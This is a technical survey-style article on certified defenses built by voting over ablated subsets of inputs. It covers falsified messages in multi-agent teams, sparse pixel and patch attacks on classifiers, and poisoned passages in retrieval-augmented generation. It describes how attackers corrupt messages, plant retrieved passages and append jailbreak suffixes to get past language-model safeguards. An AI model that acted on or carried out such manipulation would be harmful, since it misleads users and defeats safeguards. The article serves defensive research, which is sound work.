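# Ablated message ensembles: certified defense against false messages in multi-agent teams

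## False messages in a team of agents and the idea of voting over subsets

An ablated message ensemble defends an agent that acts partly on messages from its teammates when an attacker may have falsified some of those messages. In machine learning, to ablate is to withhold part of a model's input, in this case whole messages. The agent applies the same decision rule to many different small subsets of the messages and takes the action that most runs produce, or the median if actions are continuous quantities such as speeds. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* for teams trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. If the attacker controls few enough messages, counting the subsets that contain no false message can give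 a guarantee that holds whatever the false messages contain.

### The team and its messages

Consider a team of N agents, each of which sees only part of the world. At every time step, an agent makes an observation, receives a message from each teammate and picks an action. The rule it uses to pick the action is its policy, in practice a neural network that takes as input the messages and the agent's own history of observations and actions. After each step, the environment returns a reward, which is a single number. One run from start to finish is an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. This setting is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. If every agent sends messages to all the others, each agent receives n = N − 1 messages per step.

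FoodCollector, for example, is one of the environments in which Sun and colleagues tested the method. Nine agents (so n = 8) move around a flat map with a large obstacle in the middle and scattered poison, each looking for food of its own color. Over a 200-step episode, an agent loses half a point at every step while any of its food remains uneaten, and another point whenever it touches poison. Its six sensors detect only what is nearby. An agent that finds another agent's food sends that agent eight numbers, which give the sender's position and the relative distance to the food as recorded by its sensors. Each agent keeps a list of the latest messages from its eight teammates. The agents' movements do not affect one another, so any benefit of being in a team comes through the messages, and a policy trained in this environment comes to rely on them heavily.

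The designer set the message format in FoodCollector by hand. In other systems the agents learn what to send, and their messages are vectors that no human can read. The defense applies to both cases because it runs on the receiving side and doesn't require knowing how the senders produce their messages.

### What the attacker may do

The agents train in a clean setting, typically a simulator, where no message is falsified. The attack comes at deployment, once the policies are fixed. At each step, the attacker can replace up to C of the n messages sent to one agent, the victim, with arbitrary content. The victim does not know which messages are false. *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Communication*, a shorter workshop version of the work by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, gives an example in which the attacker changes a teammate's warning of a bomb at position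 (3, −1) into news of gold at the same spot.

An attacker could send false messages by tampering with the channel, or by hacking a teammate and altering its messages before they leave. Encryption stops only the first. The definition also covers broken sensors and garbled transmissions, since an accident can do no worse than the worst deliberate attack. The attacker may know the victim's policy and may coordinate the C false messages so that they support one another. A hacked agent may also escape notice if it moves about normally and lies to only one teammate.

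C must be less than n/2, so with eight messages the attacker can corrupt at most three. Sun and colleagues regard this as a mild assumption because corrupting each channel takes resources and a takeover of most channels would probably attract notice. The limit is also needed because, if four of eight teammates report food to the north and the other four report it to the south, the victim cannot tell from the messages alone which four to believe, though its own experience might help. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that hears the target is at (1, 1) after it has searched there and found nothing. The defense in that paper weights each message by how reliable it looks to the receiver. A method that relies on agreement among the messages cannot break a tie this way, so it needs the honest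 ones to be in the majority.

Much of the research on fooling neural networks instead limits how much the attacker can change an input. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied simulated drones and self-driving cars that detect objects by sharing the internal features of their networks. Their malicious agent replaces the true message m with m + δ, where no entry of δ may exceed a small bound ε. They argue that even an attacker free to send anything might choose a tiny change, because the receiver can hardly tell the result from an honest message. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, attack a single victim and limit both how many messages the attacker alters and how far each altered message is from its original, because larger or more frequent changes are easier to detect.

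Changing one word of a sentence or shifting a signal by a few bits can produce a message that is numerically far from the original, and a defense built for small ε offers no guarantee against such changes. Sun and colleagues limit the number of changed messages instead of the size of each change, so their defense covers changes of any size to at most C messages.

This does not cover a small disturbance to every message at once. Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) address that case in *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, where all n messages may change, each by at most ε. They need this bound because unlimited changes to every message would make the problem trivial, presumably because the only safe policy would be to ignore teammates altogether. They also argue that capping the number of corrupted channels is unrealistic, since any channel may be affected.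 That objection seems right for interference across a whole radio band but wrong for a hacked teammate, since an attacker who controls what a machine sends has no need to stay within ε of the true message. Neither threat model contains the other, and the choice between them depends on how one expects the attacker to get in.

### Why a tested defense may not be enough

A natural first idea is to train a filter that spots false messages. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* with two networks, one to flag suspicious messages and one to reconstruct what the sender probably meant. One of their test tasks was a game in which three predators must cooperate to catch prey. A trained attacker cut the team's return by 40% in one version of the game and 33% in another, and the filter recovered most of the lost return.

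Xue and colleagues next froze the filter and trained the attacker again, this time against the filtered team. The return fell once more, by around 30% and 20%. An attacker trained against the particular defended policy it faces is called an adaptive attacker, and a defense that looks sound against fixed attacks can fail badly against one. They responded by training the filter against a growing population of attackers, which raised the expected return from 40.74 to 41.75 in the first version of the game and from 31.91 to 35.38 in the second. This improvement was shown only for the attackers they trained, and a stronger one might do more damage.

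Image classifiers had already gone through the same cycle, with new attacks repeatedly breaking new defenses. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) concludes that experiments with existing attacks do not prove security in general. The alternative is a certificate, which is a proved statement about a system's output that holds for every attack within stated limits. For an agent in a team, an action certificate covers the action at one step, and a reward certificate covers the return over a whole episode.

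A certificate applies only within its limits. If the designer planned for two false messages and the attacker manages three, the defense may still work, but the proof no longer covers it. The certificate only ties the agent's behavior under attack to its behavior when all the messages are honest, so the policy has to behave acceptably with honest messages to begin with.

### Training on a few messages, deciding by many

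The method has a training phase and a deployment phase. The designer first chooses a subset size k, the number of messages the policy sees in each run.

At every step of training, the agent draws k of its n messages uniformly at random. The policy receives only those k messages and the agent's own history. Training can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm and involves no attacker. The resulting base policy, which Sun and colleagues call the message-ablation policy, learns to act on messages from any k teammates.

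At deployment, the agent forms every subset of k messages and runs the base policy on each, with the same history each time. If the actions are discrete, such as FoodCollector's eight directions of movement plus standing still, the agent takes the action with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration with two components, it takes the median of each component separately. This rule is called the ensemble policy. Unlike many ensembles in machine learning, which combine several separately trained networks, it uses only one, so training takes about as much computation as before. Deployment takes more because the agent runs the network once for each subset.

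The design assumes that honest messages overlap. Teammates observing the same world will often have information that supports the same decision, so an agent that hears only a few of them can still choose sensibly, and different honest subsets will tend to recommend similar actions. If each teammate had essential information that no one else had, a policy limited to k messages would do badly even without an attacker. Where the overlap exists, the agent doesn't have to work out who is lying, as long as it keeps the liars' messages from reaching too many of the subsets.

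### Counting the clean subsets

For the defense in FoodCollector, Sun and colleagues used n = 8 messages, C = 2 corrupted messages and subsets of k = 2 messages. Eight messages form 28 pairs. In 15 of these, both messages are honest, and these pairs are the clean subsets. The other 13 are contaminated, meaning that they contain at least one corrupted message. Twelve of them combine a false message with an honest one, and one contains both false messages.

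In general, with the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ for the number of ways to choose k items out of n, the counts are:

$$\text{all subsets} = \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{clean} = \binom{n-C}{k}, \qquad \text{contaminated} = \binom{n}{k} - \binom{n-C}{k}.$$

The clean share can also be written as a product of k factors:

$$\frac{\binom{n-C}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \frac{n-C}{n}\cdot\frac{n-C-1}{n-1}\cdots\frac{n-C-k+1}{n-k+1}.$$

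In the example, the clean share is 6/8 × 5/7 = 15/28, or about 54%. An attacker who falsifies a quarter of the messages therefore contaminates about 46% of the subsets. Each additional message in a subset multiplies the clean share by another factor below one, so k has to stay small. C is the maximum number of messages the attacker can corrupt at each step. If the attacker corrupts only one, 21 of the 28 pairs are clean.

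This count does not depend on what the false messages contain. The attacker can write anything in its two messages, but it cannot put them into the 15 clean pairs, so on those pairs the base policy receives the same input it would have received with no attack at that step. This is true even if the attacker has full knowledge of the network and unlimited computing power.

However, having 15 clean subsets and 13 contaminated ones does not guarantee that the clean subsets win a vote. They may disagree among themselves, and a capable attacker may be able to steer all 13 contaminated subsets toward the same bad action. A median is less vulnerable because a clean majority can keep it within the range of their own values, even when those values are scattered. The conditions under which a clean majority gives a certificate therefore differ between discrete and continuous actions.

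### Where the method came from

Yanchao Sun, Ruijie Zheng and their co-authors, from the University of Maryland, JPMorgan AI Research and Sun Yat-sen University, named their method Ablated Message Ensemble, which later papers usually shorten to AME. They released a preprint and a workshop paper in 2022. The conference version, *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*, appeared in 2023 as a poster at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

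Sun and colleagues wrote that ablated message ensembles were, to the best of their knowledge, the first certifiable defense against communication attacks in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Earlier defenses for communicating teams, such as learned filters and training against simulated attackers, had no proven guarantees. The restriction to communication attacks matters because researchers had already certified single agents against disturbances to their observations, and *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) soon provided certificates for cooperative teams using a different method.

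Levine and Feizi had already used voting over ablated inputs, with the pixels of an image. Sun and colleagues claimed to add a guarantee suited to an agent that acts repeatedly. The image method certifies a single decision with high probability, so the chance that every guarantee holds falls as the number of steps grows. The image method also has no version for continuous outputs. Sun and colleagues remove chance from the certificate by running all the subsets instead of a random sample, and they use the median to handle continuous actions.

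Other researchers still use the method as a baseline. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a message format meant to survive noisy channels. Their robustness baselines include several existing communication methods with the AME mechanism added.

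## Certifying image classifiers by voting over subsets of pixels

An image classifier faces much the same problem as an agent with untrustworthy teammates when an attacker can change a few pixels arbitrarily but not the rest. Researchers call this a sparse, or ℓ0, attack because the number of changed inputs is limited but the size of each change is not. Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation method classifies the image many times, each time from a small random selection of its pixels, and takes the most common answer. Ablated message ensembles use a counting argument from this method.

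### Classifying from a few pixels

MNIST is a standard test set of handwritten digits whose images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. To classify one of these images, the method keeps k = 45 pixels, chosen uniformly at random, and blanks out the other 739. A neural network, the base classifier, predicts the digit from the 45 pixels, and this prediction counts as one vote. The method repeats this with a new random selection each time and returns the digit with the most votes. The designer trains the base classifier on images ablated in the same way, with the same k.

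The network must distinguish missing pixels from black ones, so Levine and Feizi encode a gray pixel of brightness s as two numbers, s and 1 − s. White becomes (1, 0), black becomes (0, 1), and a missing pixel is (0, 0). At about the same time, Lee and colleagues published a competing method that filled the withheld positions with random values. The network then could not distinguish real pixels from random ones, and the guarantees were weaker, with a median of 4 certified pixels on MNIST against 8 for ablation.

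### How far the votes can move

Suppose the attacker changes ρ pixels out of P, turning the image x into x′. If a selection includes none of the changed pixels, the base classifier receives the same input from x′ as from x and casts the same vote. Only contaminated selections can vote differently. Their share of all selections is

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{P-\rho}{k}}{\binom{P}{k}},$$

which is the contaminated share from the eight-message example with pixels in place of messages.

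Let $v_i(x)$ be the share of all selections on which the base classifier answers i. Part of it comes from clean selections and is the same for x and x′. The rest comes from contaminated selections and lies between 0 and Δ for either image. The clean parts cancel when we subtract, so for every class i

$$|v_i(x')-v_i(x)|\le\Delta.$$

In the worst case, every contaminated selection voted for the winner before the attack and votes for the runner-up after it. The winner loses Δ and the runner-up gains Δ, so the gap between them shrinks by 2Δ. Writing $v_1$ for the winner's share and $v_2$ for the runner-up's, the answer cannot change if

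$$v_1(x)-v_2(x)>2\Delta.$$

This double-margin rule holds whether the votes are counted on the clean image or the attacked one. A system that receives only the attacked image can therefore count the votes on that image, and a large enough lead proves that the clean image would have produced the same answer. An agent needs the rule in this form because it cannot compare the messages it received with the honest ones.

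For MNIST with k = 45 and ρ = 8, Δ is about 37.8%, so the winner must lead by more than 75.6 percentage points. With 12 changed pixels, more than half of the selections are contaminated, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified.

Levine and Feizi used a simpler condition in their experiments, requiring the winner's share to exceed one half plus Δ. This condition needs an estimate of only one share, but it in effect assumes that all the other votes went to a single rival, so it can reject cases that the double-margin rule accepts. For example, suppose Δ = 25% and the winner has 70% of the votes, with three rivals at 10% each. The winner's lead of 60 percentage points exceeds the 50 required by the double-margin rule, but its 70% share is below the 75% required by the simpler condition.

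### What the method certified

The certified robustness of an image is the largest number of changed pixels for which the method can guarantee the correct label. Levine and Feizi report the median over a test set, counting every misclassified image as worse than zero. A median of 8 therefore means that the method guarantees the correct label for at least half of the test images against any change to 8 pixels. Besides MNIST, they tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has small color photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

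| Test set | Pixels per image | Pixels kept (k) | Accuracy with voting | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 45 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 75 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 |

The loss of accuracy is small on MNIST and large on the photographs. Increasing k, the number of pixels kept, bases each vote on more information but also makes it more likely to include a changed pixel. On MNIST, keeping 5 pixels gave 32% accuracy and no useful guarantee, while keeping 100 gave 98.8% accuracy but a median of only 4 certified pixels.

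The median guarantee on ImageNet is modest, at 16 pixels out of 50,176. It is low partly because the classifier gets many images wrong to begin with. Among the images certified for the correct class, the median was 33 pixels.

A certificate is also a lower bound on the number of pixels an attacker must change. On a subset of the MNIST test images, the best attack that Levine and Feizi tried had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the voting classifier. The minimum needed on a typical image is therefore between 8 and 31 pixels, and the proof doesn't narrow that range.

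### Why the image guarantee involves chance

There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, so nobody can run the base classifier on all of them. Levine and Feizi drew 1,000 random selections to identify the class likely to win the vote, then 10,000 more to estimate its share of the votes. They computed a lower bound on the true share from the second batch, with 95% confidence, and used that bound in the certificate.

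For instance, if the winner gets 9,000 of the 10,000 votes, the lower bound on its true share is about 89.5%. Certifying 8 changed pixels requires more than 87.8% and certifying 9 requires 91.4%, so the image is certified for 8. Because the draws are random, there is a chance of up to 5% that the true share lies below the bound. The winning class is also an estimate, so the classifier abstains when the top two classes are too close to separate.

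### Patches and structured subsets

Many physical attacks on image classifiers change pixels in only one place, for example with a sticker on a stop sign. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, considered an attacker who can change everything inside one square patch. Their earlier method covers this case in principle, because a 5 × 5 patch is 25 changed pixels. But on CIFAR-10 it certified only 13% of images when it kept 25 pixels, and none when it kept 50 or more. It did so poorly because it had to guard against 25 changed pixels scattered anywhere in the image.

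They solved this by keeping adjacent pixels. If an 8 × 8 image has a 3 × 3 patch on it, four pixels chosen separately have a 46% chance of including at least one from the patch. A 2 × 2 block overlaps the patch in only 16 of its 64 possible positions, or 25%.

Vertical strips worked best. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, and Levine and Feizi kept one strip 4 pixels wide. Strips that run past the right edge continue from the left, so there are only 32 possible strips. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them wherever it is placed, so a lead of more than 16 votes guarantees that the patch cannot change the result. Each strip contains 128 pixels, far more than the older method could keep.

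There are only 32 strips, so the classifier can evaluate all of them. This makes the vote shares exact and the certificate independent of chance, which is why the title says "de-randomized". It also takes only 32 runs per image instead of 10,000 or more. The method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against 5 × 5 patches and classified 83.8% correctly without an attack. The best earlier certified defense, from Chiang and colleagues, certified 30.3% and classified 47.8% correctly. Part of the improvement came from removing the randomness. When Levine and Feizi sampled strips at random instead of running each one once, the certified share on a validation set fell from 57.4% to 50.4%.

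The improvement depends on the attacker staying inside one patch. An attacker who can change pixels anywhere can contaminate all 32 strips by changing one pixel in every fourth column, eight pixels in total.

In an appendix, Levine and Feizi also tried a version almost identical to the one used for messages. They cut each MNIST image into a grid of 49 tiles, each 4 × 4 pixels, and ran the base classifier on every pair of tiles. A 5 × 5 patch always touches four tiles, so 990 of the 1,176 pairs avoid it. The counts are the same for an agent that receives n = 49 messages, of which C = 4 are false, and reads k = 2 at a time. Voting over the pairs certified 43.4% of images, about the same as the best result with a single block (44.0%).

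### From pixels to messages

If each message consists of d numbers, the policy of an agent with n teammates receives nd numbers from their messages. Corrupting C messages changes at most dC of these numbers. Sun and colleagues point out that a communication attack is therefore a sparse attack on the policy's input in which the changed numbers must lie in C blocks of length d.

The pixel method would apply directly, but ignoring the blocks would ruin it. In FoodCollector, eight messages of eight numbers make 64 inputs, and an attacker with C = 2 controls 16 of them. Suppose the agent kept 16 of the 64 numbers at random. The chance that all 16 come from honest messages is

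$$\frac{\binom{48}{16}}{\binom{64}{16}}\approx 0.5\%.$$

Keeping two whole messages also gives the policy 16 numbers, and 54% of those subsets are clean. The percentages differ because 16 scattered numbers come from nearly all of the messages, including the false ones. An agent that withheld individual numbers could keep only two of the 64 if more than half of its selections had to be clean, such as one teammate's horizontal position and another's distance to some food. If it kept 16, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁴ selections to consider, instead of 28 pairs of messages.

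Withholding whole messages gives up some protection, as the strips do. If an attacker alters one number in each of the eight messages, only 8 of the 64 inputs change, but every subset of messages then includes an altered one, though the threat model already excludes this attacker.

A chance of error that is acceptable for one image adds up when an agent acts at every step. With a 95% guarantee at each step, a FoodCollector agent could fail up to ten times on average in a 200-step episode. Sun and colleagues therefore run every subset instead of a sample, which takes 36 runs per step for ten agents with k = 2. They use the median for continuous actions because recommended speeds of 40 and 41 would count as a disagreement in a vote.

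In the image method every pixel is a possible target, whereas the attacker cannot rewrite an agent's own history.

The guarantees also differ. The double-margin rule guarantees that the attack leaves the answer unchanged, and an image has only one correct label. An agent may have several good actions, and honest teammates may recommend different ones, so Sun and colleagues guarantee only that the action is one the base policy would choose on some subset of the uncorrupted messages. This guarantee requires fewer votes than the double margin.

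### Retrieved documents

The same construction works for other systems that combine several sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches passages relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. An attacker who plants a false page on the web may get it into the results. There are few passages, just as there are few teammates, and the attacker controls whole passages.

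In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defense that splits the retrieved passages into separate groups and has the language model answer the question once for each group. They mostly considered the case of one malicious passage among ten.

For multiple-choice questions with one passage per group, the certificate is a vote count. Planting C passages pushes the C lowest-ranked passages out of the results and leaves the other n − C in place. If the winning answer leads by more than C votes among these, the C planted passages cannot change it. The required margin is C rather than 2C because the count already excludes the honest votes that the attacker removed.

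Free text is harder, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each response, counts each keyword at most once per response, and asks the model to answer again using only the keywords whose counts reach a threshold. To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues sort the keywords from the honest passages into three groups: those with enough votes to be kept whatever the attacker does, those with too few ever to be kept, and those in between, which the attacker can keep or remove. The certification procedure runs the model on every combination of the in-between keywords and takes the worst answer, but gives up if there are more than 15 of these keywords.

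On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. The undefended system answered 69% correctly and had no certified accuracy. RobustRAG's certified accuracy holds even against an attacker who knows the model, the defense and the question.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, use overlapping subsets, as the agents do. From eight retrieved texts they form all 56 subsets of three. They convert each text to an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and represent each subset by joining its three embeddings end to end. They then look for the subset whose joined vector is at the center of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the 56 joined vectors, measuring distance as the angle between vectors. The language model runs once, on a weighted average of the embeddings in that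 subset.

The guarantee holds because any two majorities of the same 56 subsets share at least one member. Let R be a radius large enough that a ball around the original center still holds a majority after any allowed poisoning. The new center has its own majority ball, with radius at most R, and the two balls overlap, so the centers are at most 2R apart. An approximation that makes the search practical raises the limit to three times an estimated radius.

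This is a weaker guarantee than a certified answer, because it limits how far the embedding moves but not what the language model does with it. The limits are also loose. Under attack, the average certified shift in the main experiments ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees out of a possible 180. The certificate also requires more than half of the subsets to be clean. With one poisoned text, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean, but with two, only 20 are. Tan and colleagues set the poisoning rate at 20%, which for eight texts is between one and two.

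The measured results are better than the bounds suggest. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, one common attack made an undefended system using Mistral-7B give the attacker's answer 46% of the time. PRA-RAG reduced this to 1% and RobustRAG to 9%. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question and RobustRAG took 27, because PRA-RAG doesn't run the language model once per group. PRA-RAG was not always more accurate, however. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several documents, it answered 37% correctly under the same attack, while RobustRAG answered 56% correctly. Selecting three texts out of eight may discard a fact that the answer needs.

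### Newer certificates for text and images

Researchers have also applied ablation to the text that a language model reads, ablating words instead of pixels. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests this on harmful requests with a suffix that an attacker adds to get past the model's safeguards. Masking randomly chosen tokens (words or parts of words) gave an average certified radius of 6.57 tokens, slightly more than the 6.41 from replacing them with random tokens.

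Masking words often leaves sentences that make little sense. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps with words of similar meaning and discards the versions that differ too much from the rest. It also multiplies Δ in the double-margin rule by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which is meant to reflect how well the filling preserves the meaning. A smaller γ certifies more changed words. However, the counting argument allows an attacker to flip every contaminated vote, in which case γ is 1, so any lower value needs its own justification. The filling step can also break the original proof, which works only because a withheld input has no effect at all. If the method picks a synonym by looking at a withheld word that the attacker wrote, the selection is no longer clean.

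For patches, voting over parts of the image is still one of the two main approaches. The other masks parts of the image and checks whether the prediction changes. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) replaced the base classifier with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of tiles, which improved the guarantees and reduced the computation needed. *MRCert* (2026) still uses a later variant of this method as a baseline. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that voting over blocks and strips often reduces accuracy on clean images, adds computation, and relies on assumptions about patch size and placement that may not hold for real images, such as medical scans with irregular artifacts in several places.

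An ordinary network can also be certified against sparse attacks without voting. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) bounds the network's output over large families of possible pixel changes and splits a family whenever its bound is too loose. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, yet *FocusBranch* verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The best earlier verifier verified 42.5% and 61.4%. The proofs are deterministic, and the method leaves the network unchanged, so it does not reduce its accuracy. But a minute or more per input is far too slow for an agent that has to act at every time step, and the networks tested were classifiers for small images. A vote over 28 pairs of messages needs only 28 runs of the policy and a count, whatever the size of the network.

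## Checking that the system meets the assumptions

If two of any eight messages are false, the eight form 15 clean pairs and 13 contaminated ones. Whether a real agent ever receives such a set depends on who the team's members are, what they know, what they remember and what they pass on. A designer can check most of this before deployment by reading the communication protocol and running the team in a simulator.

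### One message per sender

C is a number of messages, but designers usually start with an assumption about attackers, such as that at most one teammate will be hacked. One hacked teammate means one false message only if that teammate cannot also send messages under other names.

Suppose an agent has seven honest teammates and one hacked one, so 21 of its 28 pairs of messages are clean. The hacked machine then registers two more identities, and the agent accepts them. The agent now receives ten messages, three of them false. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 are still clean, but the number of contaminated pairs has risen from 7 to 24, so they now outnumber the clean ones.

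*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this trick. If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of false identities and each attacker can present g of them, it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of attackers. Douceur asked how a machine could tell, without outside help, that two strangers on a network are two different machines. The machine can set each stranger a puzzle that takes most of a machine's computing power. But an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. Everyone must also solve the puzzles at the same time, or the attacker can solve them one after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help much. If q members can admit a newcomer by vouching for it, q attackers can admit as many false identities as they like. Douceur concluded that large open systems need a trusted authority to certify identities.

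A team of nine robots is an easier case because its owner knows the members in advance. The owner can give each robot a cryptographic key, and each receiver can accept one message per key per step and discard the rest, so a hacked robot controls only one message per step. Robots can also look for physical signs that several names belong to one transmitter, as *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) proposes with radio signatures. But *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that methods that analyze radio signals give only probabilistic guarantees because the signals are noisy, while digital signatures allow deterministic ones. Keys are therefore a better fit for a deterministic certificate.

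Many teams of language-model agents have no such keys. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that identify an agent only by its position in the workflow, so they accept any process that answers from that position. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) reports that creating another agent identity costs close to nothing. If anyone can add agents to the team, the designer has no basis for choosing C.

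Teammates can also fail together, even when they use keys. If four robots run the same flawed software, one exploit may produce four false messages. Compromising a single relay may do the same if it carries unsigned messages from four robots. C has to be at least the number of messages one break-in could affect, multiplied by the number of break-ins the team should survive.

### Facts that only a few teammates know

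With honest senders in the majority, the vote can still discard the one message that matters. A message from a particular teammate appears in this share of the subsets:

$$\frac{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\frac{k}{n}.$$

When n = 8 and k = 2, each message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs. Suppose only one teammate has seen food to the north. At most seven pairs then contain a reason to vote for going north, and if eight of the other 21 agree on another direction, north loses. If the other votes scatter, north can win with seven votes, but the result won't be certified. A certificate takes more than 13 votes when C = 2, and more than seven even when C = 1, because one liar's message appears in as many pairs as one honest witness's.

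Combining the messages differently doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an agent always goes north when C teammates report food there and the others report nothing. An attacker who controls those C teammates can send the same reports when the only thing to the north is poison. If the agent's own history is also the same in both situations, it can't tell them apart and will go north in both. So any defense that C liars can't fool in this way must sometimes ignore true reports from C or fewer senders, even when nobody is attacking.

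If more than C teammates report the same fact, at least one of them is honest, so the agent can safely believe it. However, the attacker can change up to C of the true reports. For the agent to believe the fact under every attack, at least 2C + 1 teammates must know it, so that C + 1 true reports remain. Control theory has the same threshold for estimating a system's state from sensor readings. For linear systems without noise, *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) gives a theorem that the readings determine the state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if they would still determine it after any 2s sensors were removed. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) describes a similar condition for machines that jointly minimize a function, and warns that noise can make the required redundancy hard to achieve.

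Voting over pairs needs slightly more redundancy than this. The table below is for n = 8, C = 2 and k = 2, assuming that one informed message is enough to make a pair vote for the right action and that the attacker corrupts informed teammates first.

| Teammates who know the fact | Pairs that include it, no attack | Clean pairs that include it, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 |
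| 3 | 18 | 5 |
| 4 | 22 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 6 | 27 | 14 |

In the worst case, the attacker makes all 13 contaminated pairs vote for the same wrong action. Those votes beat the 12 that the correct action gets when five of the eight teammates know the fact, but not the 14 it gets when six know it. Pairs therefore require six teammates who know the fact, one more than the general limit. Subsets of a single message would require only five, because three honest votes beat two false ones.

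An agent's own observations can lower these requirements, because the argument applies only when its history fits both situations.

The two main test tasks of Sun and colleagues differ considerably in how much the messages overlap. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers, and each buyer picks a distributor at random. The distributors tell one another what their buyers asked for. Each message summarizes about 30 draws from the same pattern of demand, so any two messages carry much the same information. In FoodCollector, only one teammate at first sees any given piece of food, so the agent may have to wait until others pass the same spot before the vote favors going there.

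Yu and colleagues tested the method without an attack and attribute its weak results to the loss of such exclusive information. They concede that this information is also a problem for their own defense, because the receiver has trouble judging whether a message containing it is reliable.

To check for overlap, a designer can run the team in a simulator without an attacker and record, at each step, how many teammates' messages separately support the action an agent would take after hearing them all. The worst steps matter more than the average, because a team that agrees on almost everything may still depend on one scout to report a cliff edge.

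### Messages in different formats

Training on random subsets is simplest when messages are interchangeable. Sun and colleagues focus on this case, in which every teammate sends the same kind of message. In FoodCollector, each message includes the sender's position, so the receiver can use it without knowing who sent it. Shuffling the messages even helped the undefended policy, which converged in about half as many training steps.

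Sun and colleagues write that the method can be extended to teams whose members send different kinds of messages. One way is to label each message with its sender or sensor type. The receiver should take the label from the sender's key, not from the message, since an attacker can write anything in the message. Labels don't affect the count, because a clean subset of labeled messages is still the same with and without an attack. But the policy has more to learn, since messages from each of the 28 pairs of senders may need to be interpreted differently.

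Teammates that use different message formats often have different information. If only one of eight teammates carries radar, a label lets the policy interpret the radar message, but that message still appears in only 7 of the 28 pairs of messages.

### What the agent remembers

All 28 runs of the base policy also receive the agent's own history, which the theorems take as given. This assumption is reasonable if the history consists of the agent's observations and actions, because what the agent sees is real even if false messages sent it to the wrong place.

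The proof's assumptions can fail when the agent's memory contains messages. Many policies use a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. If the network updates that state after reading messages, a false message at step 1 can still affect the state at step 2. Every run then starts from the contaminated state, so none of the 28 pairs is clean in the sense the proof requires, even if the attacker has stopped. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) shows that noise added to a single past observation can persist in a trained agent's recurrent state and alter its policy far into the future.

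The FoodCollector agents don't use recurrent networks, but each agent's list of latest messages is also a memory. A teammate sends a new message only when it sees the agent's food, so an old entry may stay for many steps. The threat model limits the attacker to C messages per step but doesn't require the same C senders each time. With C = 2, an attacker who tampers with the radio channel could replace two different entries at each step. If no honest message overwrites them, the number of clean pairs falls from 15 after the first step to 6, then 1, then 0. The whole list is then false after four steps, although the attacker never exceeded its limit.

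For a stored list, C has to be the number of false entries the list may contain. If the attacker has hacked two particular teammates, that number stays at two for the whole episode. If the attacker can switch targets, entries must expire so that false ones don't accumulate. When the attacker can send k false messages per step, a list that keeps each message for L steps may contain up to Lk false entries, so a defense built for C = 2 can withstand one false message per step with L = 2. Short lifetimes also make the agent forget true sightings. InventoryManager doesn't have this problem, because the distributors send new figures at every step and the policy has no memory of old ones.

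Running statistics used to scale inputs are a less obvious kind of memory. In FoodCollector, Sun and colleagues rescale observations using a running average and standard deviation. A designer who rescales messages this way has to freeze those statistics before deployment. Otherwise a few extreme false messages would shift the average and change the input to every run.

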